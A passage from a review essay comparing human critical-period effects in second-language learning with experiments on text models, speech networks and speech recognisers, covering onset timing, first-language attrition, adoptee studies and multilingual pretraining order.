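After six epochs per language, the sequential models did slightly better in English than the interleaved ones, whereas people do better when they start a second language early. The gap between schedules was clearer for RoBERTa than for GPT-2, which scored about 75% on BLiMP under both. These results combine both L1s and three training configurations, so they don't depend on a single run.

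Constantinescu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 epochs per language, in case entrenchment needed more time. Each sequential model trained on almost 29 billion tokens of German or Finnish before any English. The extra training helped the interleaved models catch up to scores similar to those of the sequential models, and there was still no onset effect. However, they ran each condition only once and left out the sequential-interleaved schedule.

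In the six-epoch experiment, the monolingual models outperformed all the bilingual ones. Constantinescu and colleagues count this as another difference from people, since early human bilinguals resemble monolinguals in their L2. But the monolingual models had also trained on twice as much English, so their lead doesn't necessarily mean that learning a second language does harm.

*Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (Zeng, Feng and Frank, 2026) compared GPT-2 models trained on two languages with models trained only on English. Commercial language models wrote 100 million words of English conversation between parents and children, then translated them into Spanish, Chinese and Dutch. Each bilingual model trained on 50 million words of English and 50 million of another language, while its control trained on 50 million words of English alone. The bilingual models matched the controls on English grammar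 and word meaning, and also learned the other language. Mixing the languages in different ways, such as giving each speaker one language or switching in the middle of a sentence, made little difference to these scores.

The same held for real conversations. Models trained on a 29-million-word collection of transcribed speech between children and their carers scored 72.1% on a grammar test with English alone and 73.3% with Spanish added, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Even shuffling the order of the Spanish words in the artificial conversations did not change the English results.

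Zeng and colleagues varied how the languages were mixed but not when the second language started, so they did not test for an onset effect. Their result still helps interpret the earlier one. If a second language does so little harm to the English learned beside it, the interleaved models probably trailed the monolingual ones because they were trained on half as much English. The sequential models' small lead over the interleaved models then more likely came from something that helped the sequential models than from confusion in the interleaved ones.

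Continuing to train on L1 had no consistent effect on that lead. The sequential-interleaved GPT-2 models learned English less well than the sequential ones, as if L1 training interfered, but the sequential-interleaved RoBERTa models learned it better than their sequential counterparts.

### Losing the first language

To study attrition, Constantinescu and colleagues switched to English as the L1, so that they could track its loss with the full set of English tests. The models trained on English for six epochs and then on German or Finnish. The sequential models lost their English rapidly once the English text stopped, and their final perplexity suggested that they had forgotten almost all of it. The sequential-interleaved models, which continued to receive English text, kept all of their English.

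GLUE scores fell much less than BLiMP scores. Constantinescu and colleagues think this is because the training before each GLUE task exposes the model to some English again. The smaller drop could also reflect savings, where the model relearns English faster than it could have learned it the first time. Comparing the model with one trained only on German or Finnish would test this.

Longer L1 training did not prevent the loss either, which was still substantial when models switched to English after 48 epochs of German or Finnish. A teenager who emigrates has much less experience of L1 than this and usually keeps it. Part of the reason may be, as Constantinescu and colleagues mention, that people can keep talking to themselves in L1 when nobody around them speaks it. A language model gets no such practice unless the researcher supplies it, and none of these experiments tested how little L1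 text would be enough to prevent the loss.

A model can retain some grammar after losing the ability to predict L1 text. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, trained 16 GPT-2 models on English paired with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek, with either language first. Half of the models were "sequential" and switched entirely to L2 at the midpoint of training. The other half, called "simultaneous", also trained on L1 alone until the midpoint, then on an equal mixture of both languages. L2 therefore started equally late in both groups, so the study compares losing L1 text with keeping it.

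Arnett and colleagues looked for structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence pattern that has just come up. After "the nurse gives a key to the driver", people become more likely to say "the boy sends a letter to his aunt" than "the boy sends his aunt a letter". This can happen across languages in bilingual people, which suggests that the two languages share some representation of the pattern. The researchers gave each model a sentence in L1 and compared the probabilities it assigned to two phrasings of the same L2 sentence. In one language pair they followed closely, the effect was stable within 600 training steps of the first L2 text, or about 5 million L2 tokens.

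The sequential models became much worse at predicting L1 after the switch. But at the end of training, an L1 sentence still primed the matching L2 pattern in all the Dutch and Spanish models and in the model that went from English to Polish. The priming was weaker than in the models that kept their L1, and it did not survive for Greek. Training on L2 may therefore preserve the parts of L1 grammar that L2 also uses.

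English mixed into the Dutch training text could explain some of this. Arnett and colleagues suspect it was there because models training on Dutch were already improving at English before the midpoint. A model that switched from English to Dutch may therefore have kept receiving a little English, which would have slowed its loss of English.

### Other first languages

If an L1 interferes with a late L2, the amount of interference might depend on how different the two languages are. Constantinescu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with ten natural languages as L1s, ranging from Dutch and German to Arabic and Korean, using 100 million tokens of each either before the English or alongside it. They also used a separate collection of English as the most similar L1 and the programming language Java as the least similar.

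Models generally predicted English worse when their L1 was less closely related to it, but the differences were small. Perplexity per character was around 2.3 to 2.5, and most models were within 0.1 to 0.3 of the monolingual one. A perplexity of 2.4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.4 equally likely characters. BLiMP scores did not follow this pattern. Starting with the other English collection helped most, but Java helped more than most of the natural languages.

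The variation in BLiMP scores may be mostly noise from the random starting weights, as Constantinescu and colleagues say. Still, if the effect of L1 depended on how closely its grammar resembled that of English, a programming language should have been the worst preparation. They suggest that relatedness may matter early in L2 training and then stop mattering as the models train on more English. That would fit the advantage Oba and colleagues found for French and German, since the models in Oba and colleagues' study had learned far less English by the end, but Constantinescu and colleagues do not explain the disagreement.

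### The restart of the learning rate

The learning rate fell steadily during training, and Constantinescu and colleagues reset it when the sequential models began the second language. They acknowledge that this may have made the late learners artificially plastic and so contributed to the absence of an onset effect. They say they wanted to follow normal practice, since engineers usually reset the rate when they train an existing model on new material.

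A short calculation gives a better defence of the restart. Suppose the English text takes *N* training steps and the learning rate falls linearly from a peak of η to zero, ignoring the brief warm-up. In the interleaved run, the English steps are spread evenly across one schedule of 2*N* steps, so their average rate is η/2 and their rates add up to *N*η/2. In the sequential run, English has its own full schedule of *N* steps, and the sum is the same. Without a restart, English would get only the second half of the 2*N*-step schedule, where the rate falls from η/2 to zero, and the sum would be *N*η/4.

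By this measure, the restart gives late English the same total as early English, and leaving it out would halve the total for late English. But the restart probably exaggerates attrition.

Constantinescu and colleagues worry that successful learning may itself require a predetermined loss of plasticity, because engineers lower the learning rate precisely to help networks learn better. Learning in models of this size doesn't seem to require it. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, trained English-only GPT-2 models with a falling learning rate and with one that stayed constant after a warm-up. The models scored 77.14% and 77.08%, respectively, on the BLiMP grammar benchmark.

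### Finishing on the second language

The sequential models' recent practice in English could have raised their scores and hidden a disadvantage from starting it late. Constantinescu and colleagues' results make that unlikely for RoBERTa, where the sequential-interleaved models did best, followed by the sequential and then the interleaved models. The sequential-interleaved and interleaved models both finished on a mixture of languages, so recent practice doesn't explain the gap between them. However, the sequential-interleaved models had twice as much L1 training, which may have helped. For GPT-2, recent practice could still have hidden a disadvantage, because both schedules that finished on a mixture did worse than the sequential one.

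### Too few starting points

In these experiments, English began at the start, after six epochs of L1, or after 48. The last two conditions also differ in how much English followed, so the results can't be plotted as a single curve comparable to the human age curve.

In every late-onset condition, the second language began very late. Six epochs of German amount to more than 2 billion words, over 20 times the 100 million that Oba and colleagues roughly estimate for a human learner's exposure. That makes the experiment a demanding test of the simplest form of entrenchment, in which resistance grows with every sentence of L1. But the experiment would probably not detect a sensitive stage early in the first epoch. Such a stage is plausible, because blurred images did the most harm at an intermediate point in training.

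Issam and colleagues trained GPT-2 models for 64,000 steps, with a constant learning rate after the warm-up, and added English to the L1 at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000. They repeated this with 15 first languages. They compared each model's answers on BLiMP with those of a model trained only on English, and counted separately the pairs that only the bilingual model got right and the pairs that only the bilingual model got wrong.

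The later English training began, the more the model's English grammar depended on its first language (L1). When both languages started together, the correlation between the L1's syntactic distance from English and the number of extra mistakes was 0.37, which was not statistically significant. With the latest onset, it was 0.74. But a later start also meant less English training. If the mixed batches were half English, its share of all training fell from 50% with the earliest onset to 37.5%, 25% and finally 12.5%. Poorly learned English could produce the same pattern without any loss of plasticity.

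A smaller control experiment separated the two explanations. For the models that started English at steps 16,000 and 32,000, Issam and colleagues trained matching models on the same unequal amounts of L1 and English, but mixed the two languages from the start. They then put an L1 translation before each English pair and counted how often it changed the model's answer. Translations caused both more helpful and more harmful changes in the late starters than in the models with early English, and the difference was larger for harmful changes.

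This result is the closest that text models have come to a human-like disadvantage from starting late with equal practice. An L1 translation disturbed the late starters' English more, even though they had received more English towards the end of training. The result falls short of an onset effect because the test measured the change caused by the translation, not how good the model's English was without one. Many bilingual people would recognise the situation, but tests of late learners' grammar don't normally begin each question with a sentence in their first language.

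### Whether the models learned well enough

The strong experiential claim is about successful learners, and models that score 75% on BLiMP may not count as successful, since people agree with the test's answers 89% of the time. Constantinescu and colleagues reply that their models did about as well as the strongest baseline in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. Higher scores generally required less realistic training. The researchers don't expect a better model of the same type to behave differently, but say future work should check this.

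Their own results give some reason for doing so. Going from 6 to 48 epochs improved the interleaved models and nearly eliminated the late learners' advantage. Two training lengths are too few to tell whether that advantage would become a disadvantage if a model learned both languages even better. The experiment is still a good counterexample to the claim that any network that learns one language reasonably well must become worse at learning another.

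### Spare capacity and the older simulations

Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that their models did not show the entrenchment found in the small simulations because modern language models have enough capacity to learn L1 thoroughly and still learn L2. They did not test this explanation with smaller models.

Evidence from smaller text models gives the capacity explanation little support. Oba and colleagues' models were about a seventh the size of GPT-2, and training on a first language still improved their English. Zeng and colleagues reduced their bilingual models from 124 million weights to 39 million and then 16 million and found no clear harm from the second language, though they trained these models on both languages from the start. If capacity is the explanation, an onset effect should appear somewhere below this size, or with more text for the same number of weights.

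The text-model results also conflict less with Ellis and Lambon Ralph's than they seem to, because Ellis and Lambon Ralph's early items kept their advantage only while they stayed in training. The sequential-interleaved schedule also keeps L1 in training, and this continued practice lowered GPT-2's final level of English. The new result from the text models is that a late L2 can still catch up with an early one when L1 training stops, perhaps because much of what a model learns from one language is useful for another.

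Spare capacity could also run out. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that their model closest in size to GPT-2 began to lose plasticity after about 280 billion tokens, roughly ten times the L1 training in the 48-epoch experiment. The comparison is only a rough guide because they used fresh text, while the 48-epoch experiment repeated the same 600 million tokens. Still, it suggests that GPT-2 might show an onset effect after much longer L1 training.

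### Individual rules and the sound of words

An average grammar score can hide an effect confined to a few rules. In *Probing for experience-driven critical period effects in a large language model*, Muller, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at the fine-grained rules used in earlier human studies, which Constantinescu and colleagues had not discussed. Learning patterns varied from rule to rule but mostly showed no sign of a human-like critical-period effect.

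Muller and colleagues conclude that experience alone does not drive these effects in second-language grammar. A model's behaviour is not enough to justify that conclusion about people. Constantinescu and colleagues more cautiously treat their results as only weak evidence that people need an innate mechanism.

Written text may also leave out part of what makes a late second language hard to learn. In *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs*, Theodoropoulos, Lymperaiou and Filandrianos (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2 models on the same material, with one model given ordinary spelling and the other given phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on German, Swedish, Persian or Basque, then for 20,000 steps on a mix of that language and English.

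In models trained on ordinary spelling, the L1 had no consistent influence on English grammar, and Persian was about as good a first language as Swedish. In models trained on phonemes, German and Swedish, whose syntax is closer to that of English, led to higher scores than Persian and Basque on all three grammar tests. On the simplest test, scores ranged from 79.7% to 83.8% with spelling and from 69.5% to 76.1% with phonemes. Theodoropoulos and colleagues started English at the same point in every bilingual model, so their experiment could not test whether the timing mattered. But if the L1 has a stronger influence on models that learn from sounds, experiments with written text may underestimate how much a late start harms second-language learning.

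## Switching languages in speech models

Real speech is much messier than phonemes written as symbols. No two people say a word in quite the same way, and no gaps separate one sound from the next. How people hear and pronounce a second language is also among the clearest signs of when they started learning it. Children who start after the age of 7 tend to perceive second-language sounds less precisely and have more of an accent than those who start earlier, as *Age-related sensitive periods influence visual language discrimination in adults* reports, and even people who start before then have trouble with some sounds.

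Practice matters too. *L1 variation and L2 acquisition* reports that German speakers who had spent seven or eight months in an English-speaking environment barely distinguished the vowels of *bed* and *bad*, while others who had spent about seven and a half years there kept them clearly apart.

### Ten starting points for English

In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) varied when L2 training began in HuBERT, a network that learns from recordings without transcripts. The training program hides short stretches of audio, and the network predicts a label for each hidden moment from the surrounding sound. A program produces these labels by grouping similar slices of sound.

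Koga and colleagues used recordings of parents talking at home to children between 1 and 5 years old, with the children's speech removed. They paired English with either Japanese, using 106.5 hours of each language, or French, using 81.6 hours of each. They trained networks on the first language for 120,000 steps and saved copies at ten points, from step 5,000 to the end. They then trained each copy for another 120,000 steps, either on the second language alone or on a mixture of both. Within each of these settings, every network had the same amount of training on the second language, so the experiment is a proper test for an onset effect. Its ten starting points also give the kind of curve that the text experiments lacked.

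The test measured how well the networks told English speech sounds, or phones, apart. Each item had three short recordings, for example one speaker's "dig" and "dog" and another speaker's "dig". The researchers compared the network's internal responses to the three, taken from its ninth layer:

Δ = distance(non-matching word, test word) − distance(matching word, test word)

An item counts as correct if Δ is positive, meaning that the network's response to the second speaker's "dig" is closer to the first speaker's "dig" than to "dog". All 2,214 items were in English, so English was the L2 in the experiments on late learning and the L1 in those on attrition.

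Accuracy in English generally rose or stayed level when networks started English later, after more training in Japanese or French. This held whether or not training in the first language continued alongside English. French was usually better preparation than Japanese, even though the French-English networks trained on fewer hours of English. Koga and colleagues attribute this to the greater similarity between French and English sounds.

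Yet every network that started with another language did worse than one trained for 120,000 steps on English alone. Across the English-only network and the ten later starts, performance was best with no earlier language, dropped after a little Japanese or French, and partly recovered as that earlier training got longer. If entrenchment were the cause, the longest L1 training should have done the most harm.

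### The extra round of training

The way HuBERT gets its labels may explain much of this curve. Training is normally done in rounds. In the first round, the labels come from simple acoustic measurements. In the second, a new network starts from scratch and learns to predict labels based on what the first network learned. Koga and colleagues trained the English-only network for two rounds, both on English. The late starters learned English in a third round, with labels from the saved copy of the L1 network.

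A network that switched to English after 5,000 steps therefore got its English labels from a copy that had barely begun to learn Japanese or French, while one that switched after 120,000 steps got them from a much better trained copy. This difference could explain why networks with more L1 experience scored higher in English, even if all of them were equally able to learn. The labels could also explain the gap between the switched networks and the English-only network, because only the English-only network got its labels from a network trained on English.

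Koga and colleagues chose this arrangement to imitate someone hearing a new language through the categories of the old one. They acknowledge that the extra round may have limited the results, although HuBERT's developers had found that a third round makes little difference when the language stays the same. Giving all the late starters the same labels would show how much the labels contributed.

Two runs per condition also give little idea of how much the scores vary by chance. The upward trend is more convincing than any single score because it appeared with both first languages and in both training settings.

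### Forgetting English

The attrition results were also the opposite of the human pattern, in which losing contact with a language early does the most damage. When HuBERT networks trained on English were then trained only on another language, those with the most English training lost the most accuracy at telling English phones apart, while those with the least English training improved.

But these results are changes in score, measured from just before L2 training to the end. A network with only 5,000 steps of English is likely to improve with any further practice with speech, and it has much less English to lose than a well-trained network. The change alone doesn't show which network finished with better English, or that longer training on English made the language more fragile. Continued training on English prevented the loss in late switchers, as continued training on L1 text did in the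 text models.

HuBERT may also be poorly suited to this question because it may lack a bias that humans have towards the sounds of their native language. Koga and colleagues cite earlier work in which HuBERT, trained on clean speech, didn't develop this bias. A network with little of it has less to interfere with a second language. The advantage of French over Japanese suggests that the L1 had some influence here, but English was the only language tested.

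Koga and colleagues conclude that critical-period effects are not an inevitable result of statistical learning, and that explaining them requires innate mechanisms. Their results support the first claim, subject to the problem with the labels, but do not establish the second, because one network's failure to show an effect does not rule out other ways learning might produce it.

### Adoptees and their birth language

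International adoptees are the closest human counterpart to a network that switches languages completely. A child adopted from Korea by a French family may suddenly stop hearing Korean. The adoptees' new language then replaces the old one, and as adults they usually remember nothing of it.

In *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) found no sign that adults who had left Korea for France in childhood retained any Korean. These adults did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never been exposed to it, and brain scans of the two groups listening to Korean sentences looked similar. Pallier and his colleagues suggested a version of the experiential account, in which losing the first language completely had let the brain's language network reset, leaving it free to acquire French fully.

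A test of the birth language's sounds gave a different result. In Chinese, a syllable's pitch pattern, called its tone, can change a word's meaning. Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, scanned the brains of girls aged 9 to 17 while they distinguished Chinese tones. Some had been adopted from China into French-speaking families at an average age of about 13 months and had gone more than 12 years without Chinese. These adoptees used a region on the left side of the brain, as Chinese–French bilinguals did, whereas girls who had only known French used the corresponding region on the right. The adoptees had no conscious memory of Chinese, but their brains still processed tone as part of language.

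The most direct evidence that such a trace is useful comes from savings in relearning, which Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885. In *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017) trained 29 Dutch-speaking adults born in Korea and 29 matched Dutch speakers to distinguish three Korean consonants that all sound roughly like *t* to a Dutch listener. These consonants distinguish the Korean words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask".

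The training took 13 sessions over 10 to 12 days. The two groups started out equally poor, but the adoptees improved faster, and most of their advantage appeared in the first half. The adoptees did no better than the other group at recognising Korean childhood words, so they had not simply remembered some Korean. About half of them had left Korea at 3 to 5 months old and the rest at 17 months or later, but both subgroups had the same advantage.

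In a companion paper, *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017), Korean listeners judged the same people's pronunciation. The listeners identified the adoptees' consonants more accurately after training, although the difference was not statistically reliable when the analysis treated speakers, rather than listeners, as the sample. The paper also describes an earlier study of adults who had taken Korean classes for about two years, in which adoptees perceived Korean sounds no better than their classmates. Savings may therefore be visible only early in relearning, before other learners catch up.

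Some traces of a first language are detectable even without practice. In *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of young adults adopted from China to Sweden at an average age of 18 months. The participants watched a silent film while hearing repeated syllables with an occasional change in tone or vowel. The adoptees and native Chinese speakers responded more strongly to the tone change than to a Swedish vowel change, but native Swedish speakers did not. People with stronger responses to the Chinese tone also tended to respond more strongly to the Swedish vowel, the opposite of what one would expect if the old language were crowding out the new one.

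Knowledge of words and sentences seems to survive less well than sensitivity to speech sounds. *Evidence for preserved phonetic sensitivity to lexical tones in Chinese international adoptees* (Chang, Perrachione and Lim) found that nine adoptees in the United States distinguished tones better than other English speakers, though worse than Mandarin speakers. However, they showed no sign of automatically processing the meanings of Chinese words they heard, and they recognised Chinese sentences no better than other English speakers did. The sample is very small, and six of the nine had encountered Mandarin again since their adoption, usually in college.

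Adoptees' command of their new language is also evidence against a complete reset. In *Dominant-language replacement*, Hyltenstam, Bylund and colleagues (2009) draw on Korean and Latin American adoptees in Sweden to argue that losing L1 does not improve final command of L2, and that age still affects both how much L1 is lost and how well people master L2. They prefer a maturational explanation. If they are right, interference from an L1 in daily use cannot be the only reason late learners fall short, because the adoptees no longer use theirs.

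### Speech recognisers that change language

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) simulated adoption in speech recognisers, networks that turn recordings into text. One of the researchers, Denise Klein, had also worked on the brain scans of Chinese adoptees. Each network had a 12-layer encoder that processed the sound and a decoder that used the result to produce the words piece by piece. The researchers trained the networks on French, German and English, with about 1,000 hours of speech available in each language.

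An adoptee network typically trained on its first language for 8,400 steps, or five epochs. By then it had basic proficiency but was far from fully trained. German networks got 13.8% of words wrong, and French ones 34.2%. Training then switched entirely to the second language. The network kept its weights, and only the recordings and the set of word pieces changed.

The learning rate rose steadily over the first 12,000 steps and then stayed constant. It never decayed, so traces of the first language couldn't have survived merely because later steps were too small to erase them. The whole first-language stage fell within this warm-up, so unless the warm-up restarted at the switch, the second language was trained with larger steps than the first. That makes the survival of any trace more striking. Leaving out the usual decay raised the error rate slightly. One extra epoch with a falling rate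 would have lowered the German error rate from 6.17% to 5.34%.

In the networks that switched from German to French, performance on German collapsed quickly. Plantinga and colleagues tracked this by connecting the encoder, as it changed, to the decoder of a network trained only on German. Within 4,000 steps of the switch, this combination predicted only 25.9% of German word pieces correctly. That is roughly chance, since a decoder fed shuffled audio got 25.4% right by guessing from the preceding text. This test measures whether the old decoder can still use the encoder's output, so some information about German may remain in a form that the decoder can't read.

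Switching languages did not hurt the networks' French. The adoptee networks reached 80% accuracy in 30% fewer French training steps than networks trained on French from the start, as the mathematical models suggest for related languages. After the same total number of training steps, the adoptee networks scored 93.6% and the French-only networks 93.7%, even though the adoptee networks had 8,400 fewer steps of French. These results show no sign of an onset effect, but a switch this early is not a strong test for one.

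### Finding the traces

To see what remained, Plantinga and colleagues compared how different networks organise the same sounds. They used the distances between sounds rather than the activity of individual units, because two networks trained on the same language from different random weights may use different units for the same job. Similarly, two maps of a country can be matched by the distances between its cities, even if one map is upside down.

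The researchers took 500 German recordings that no network had trained on and averaged the activity in a given layer over each one. For each network, they calculated how similar these averages were for every pair of recordings, 124,750 pairs in all, and ranked the pairs from most to least alike. They then measured how closely the rankings from two networks matched. This method is called representational similarity analysis.

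The upper limit for agreement was the level found between networks trained on the same language from different starting weights, and the lower limit was the level between a German-only and a French-only network, since even these two have something in common. If French had erased every trace of German, the adoptee network should have been no closer to the German-only network than a French-only network was.

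After the switch from German to French, the similarity of the network's four lowest layers to those of the German-only network settled at 8.3% above the lower limit on this scale (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%). The score stopped falling after about 15,000 steps of French, long after the network had lost its usable German. The upper eight layers kept almost no trace of the German training.

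Some of this trace might have come from learning any Germanic language first. The researchers therefore included control networks that switched from English to French and were never trained on German. These networks scored 6.3%, so most of the similarity did not depend on German itself. The two confidence intervals overlapped.

A second test separated the two groups better. Plantinga and colleagues froze each network and trained a simple classifier to identify German phonemes from the activity in a single layer, so the classifier could only use information that was already there. It worked best on the middle layers, 5 to 8. The adoptee networks' advantage over French-only networks was largest in layers 1 to 4, smaller in layers 5 to 8, and absent above that. They also beat the control networks in both lower groups of layers for all six switches between the three languages. Early exposure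 therefore left information specific to the lost language, as well as information that related languages share.

### A peak after limited exposure

In another experiment, the researchers varied the length of first-language training between two and five epochs, for four of the language switches. For this they used a slightly different score,

trace = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

where *s* is the adoptee network's similarity to a network trained only on its first language, and *b* is the similarity between networks trained only on one or the other language. Averaged over the four switches, the trace in the lowest layers rose from about 4% after 3,400 steps to about 8% after 5,000. It peaked between 5,000 and 6,700 steps and had started to decline slightly by 8,400.

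Plantinga and colleagues call this an optimal window. That is a strong description for a curve based on so few lengths, especially since the trace kept growing in networks that went from English to French. The learning rate was also rising throughout, so networks with a longer first stage had more experience and were taking larger steps by the end of it. The curve does suggest that traces don't simply accumulate with exposure. This fits the findings on Korean adoptees, for whom a few months of Korean gave the same advantage as a few years.

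### Relearning German

To test whether the faint similarity between networks had any practical effect, Plantinga and colleagues trained the finished French recognisers on German and counted the steps each one took to reach 70% accuracy. Networks that had earlier been trained on German needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only networks (confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%) and 12.8% fewer than the controls that had started with English. This faster relearning is known as savings, and the text models lacked a comparison of this kind.

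The two figures imply that starting with English saved less than 2% of the steps. Yet by the similarity measure, the trace in the English-first networks was about three-quarters as large as in the German-first ones. Similarity to a German network therefore poorly predicts how quickly a network will relearn German. Either only a small part of the measured trace helps with relearning, or the measure is too noisy to separate the two groups.

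The researchers then exchanged layers between adoptee and French-only networks to locate the advantage. After each exchange, they trained the network on French for 2,000 steps, with most of the weights frozen, so that the new layers could adjust to the rest of the network. They then taught it German. Exchanging the lowest layers shrank the adoptee networks' advantage more than exchanging the middle or upper ones. Plantinga and colleagues write in the abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in the introduction only that the exchange removed a significant fraction of it. Either way, this is better evidence than the similarity scores, because the researchers changed the layers and observed the effect on learning.

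They explain the result by the order in which a network processes speech. Every later layer depends on the earliest ones, so a large change to the early layers would disrupt all the layers after them, while a change near the end disrupts little. They see a parallel in the image networks, which recovered from upside-down pictures but not from blurred ones.

A simpler possibility is that French training requires little change in the lowest layers, because German and French need many of the same basic acoustic features. In the matrix-completion models, extra patterns from an earlier task also persisted when nothing in the new task removed them. The layer exchange shows where the useful trace lies, but not whether those layers resist change or whether the new language required little change in them.

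The human evidence on this point is mixed. Choi and her co-authors argue that adoptees retain abstract knowledge of Korean, because their training on its three versions of *t* carried over to *p* and *k*. But the three-way distinction depends on similar cues in all these consonants (the delay before the voice starts and the pitch of the following vowel). Greater sensitivity to those cues might be enough to explain the result. Plantinga and colleagues likewise suggest that adoptees could pass such tests using low-level acoustic information, without intact phoneme categories.

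### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

Koga and colleagues treat their results as evidence for innate mechanisms, while Plantinga and colleagues argue that experience should be the default explanation. Their findings conflict much less than their interpretations. A longer delay before the second language did not make the network worse at that language in either study. Both studies also found that a network that had learned its first language reasonably well lost some or all of its ability in it once training in that language stopped.

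Each study also left out the other's main measurement. Koga and colleagues never retrained their networks on the first language, so they couldn't have found savings. They also took all their measurements from the ninth layer, because earlier work had found that it represents phonemes well. Plantinga and colleagues found no advantage from the lost language in layers that high. Layers in different networks don't correspond exactly, but HuBERT could easily have kept a similar trace in a lower layer without affecting the scores. Plantinga and colleagues did not test whether longer first-language training protects that language or lowers final performance in the second.

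The networks were also trained differently. HuBERT learned from around a hundred hours of household speech without transcripts, while the recognisers learned to transcribe about ten times as much speech. These differences could affect what a network retains after a change of language, and nobody has yet run both sets of tests on the same network.

Savings are also not necessarily a critical-period effect. The relearning experiment compared networks trained on German early with networks never trained on it, so it shows that experience can have a lasting effect after the ability it produced has gone, but not that the experience had to come early. To test that, researchers would have to give some networks the same 8,400 steps of German in the middle of their French training, return them to French for just as long, and compare how quickly they and the early-German networks relearn German. Slower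 relearning in the networks trained on German later would show that timing matters, while equal speeds would suggest that the recognisers retain what they learn about sounds but have no critical period.

The human studies rarely allow this comparison either, since few people spend a year immersed in Korean as adults and then never hear it again. According to Hyltenstam and colleagues, adoptees who start their new language later tend to master it less completely, even though they have stopped using the old one. Neither set of networks has reproduced this result. The recognisers kept traces of their first language and learned the second just as well.

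## Data order and model size in language model pretraining

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict general text, can run to trillions of tokens. Engineers have to decide whether to mix all the material from the start or hold some of it back. If models never fully mastered late material, holding it back would hurt their performance. The experiments on this are mostly larger than those modelled on human learners, but few keep the amount of practice equal.

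### Introducing languages in stages

Two studies of language order reached opposite conclusions. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion weights on four schedules. The first mixed all the languages throughout training. The second used only English for the first quarter of training. The third began with English, added Arabic, Chinese and Russian after a quarter of training, and added the remaining languages at the halfway point. The fourth began with those four languages and added the rest after a quarter of training.

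Adding new languages always made the model temporarily worse at the ones it already knew. The final average loss on the remaining languages was about the same on every schedule. The model did better on English when English came first, but Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the amount of English data, since the schedule with the lowest English loss also contained the most English.

If the full mixture was the same in every run, a language added at the halfway point got only half as much training as it would have had from the start. This difference in quantity should have looked like an onset effect, yet the late languages caught up. An average over many languages could still hide a lasting disadvantage in a few of them.

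Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Language Exposure Matters*, found that introducing languages in stages did harm compared with mixing them from the start. Their models had 110 million weights and made ten passes through 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in English, Dutch and Chinese. The primary language supplied between 50% and 90% of the text. Mixed training shuffled all the text together, while staged training began with only the primary language and then used a balanced mixture of all three. Both methods used the same text the same number of times.

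Mixed training gave a higher average score across the three languages than staged training in all 15 comparisons. Staging lowered scores most for the languages introduced late. When English made up 80% of the text, staging lowered the Dutch score from 46.6 to 40.8 and the Chinese score from 44.4 to 40.2, while the English score barely changed. Recency can't explain these drops, because Dutch and Chinese made up two-thirds of the final stage of staged training but only a fifth of the text in mixed training.

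This looks like an onset effect, but the learning rate was falling. It followed a cosine curve, and the second stage carried on from wherever the first had left it. Suppose a single curve covers both stages and ends at zero, and ignore the short warm-up. If the late languages start after a fraction *f* of training, their average learning rate, relative to mixed training, is

1 − sin(π*f*) / (π(1 − *f*))

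The table sets this figure beside the number of points by which mixed training beat staged training.

| Training before the other languages start | English primary | Dutch primary | Chinese primary | Late languages' average learning rate, relative to mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.12 | 1.61 | 0.01 | 70% |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 70% | 3.29 | 2.66 | 1.25 | 14% |
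| 85% | 1.93 | 1.81 | 3.22 | 4% |

Each condition was run only once, so the small gaps could be noise, although it would be surprising if mixed training came out ahead in all 15 comparisons by chance. Averaged over the three primary languages, the gap stays below one point when the other languages start no later than 55% of the way through training, although it is 1.61 points for Dutch-primary training at the earliest start. The average exceeds two points when they start at 70% or 85%, by which time the steps have become very small.

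Much of the conflict between the two studies may come from the length of the first stage. Foroutan and colleagues introduced every language by the halfway point of training. For delays in roughly that range, most of the gaps that Hwang and colleagues found were small. The learning rates also differed. In the larger models, the rate stayed constant after the warm-up until the last 20% of training, so languages introduced late were still trained mostly at the full rate. Constantinescu and colleagues restarted the learning rate when English began, and their models that started English late showed no onset effect, even after spending half of their training on another language.

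The amount of text could also matter. Foroutan and colleagues generally trained on at least 100 billion tokens, a thousand times as much text as the smaller study. In the smaller study, a language with a 10% share had only 10 million tokens, repeated ten times. The matrix-completion models predicted an onset effect in this situation, where the late material is too scarce to correct what the network learned first. The studies also used different measures. One reported how well models predicted text, and the other averaged scores on a range of tests.

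The final mixture is a less likely cause, because the balanced last stage in the smaller study should have helped the late languages, and they still did worse. Repeating the run with a 70% first stage at a constant learning rate would show how much of the gap comes from the learning rate schedule.

### Model size and sensitivity to early data

Constantinescu and colleagues suggested that modern language models avoid entrenchment because they have capacity to spare. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested a version of this idea. They trained pairs of networks of the same size. One began with the target material and the other with something else, and then both went through the same second phase, made up mostly of target material. What they call primacy sensitivity is the gap that remains:

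Δ(*N*) = lim<sub>*t*→∞</sub> [ℓ<sub>other first</sub>(*t*) − ℓ<sub>target first</sub>(*t*)]

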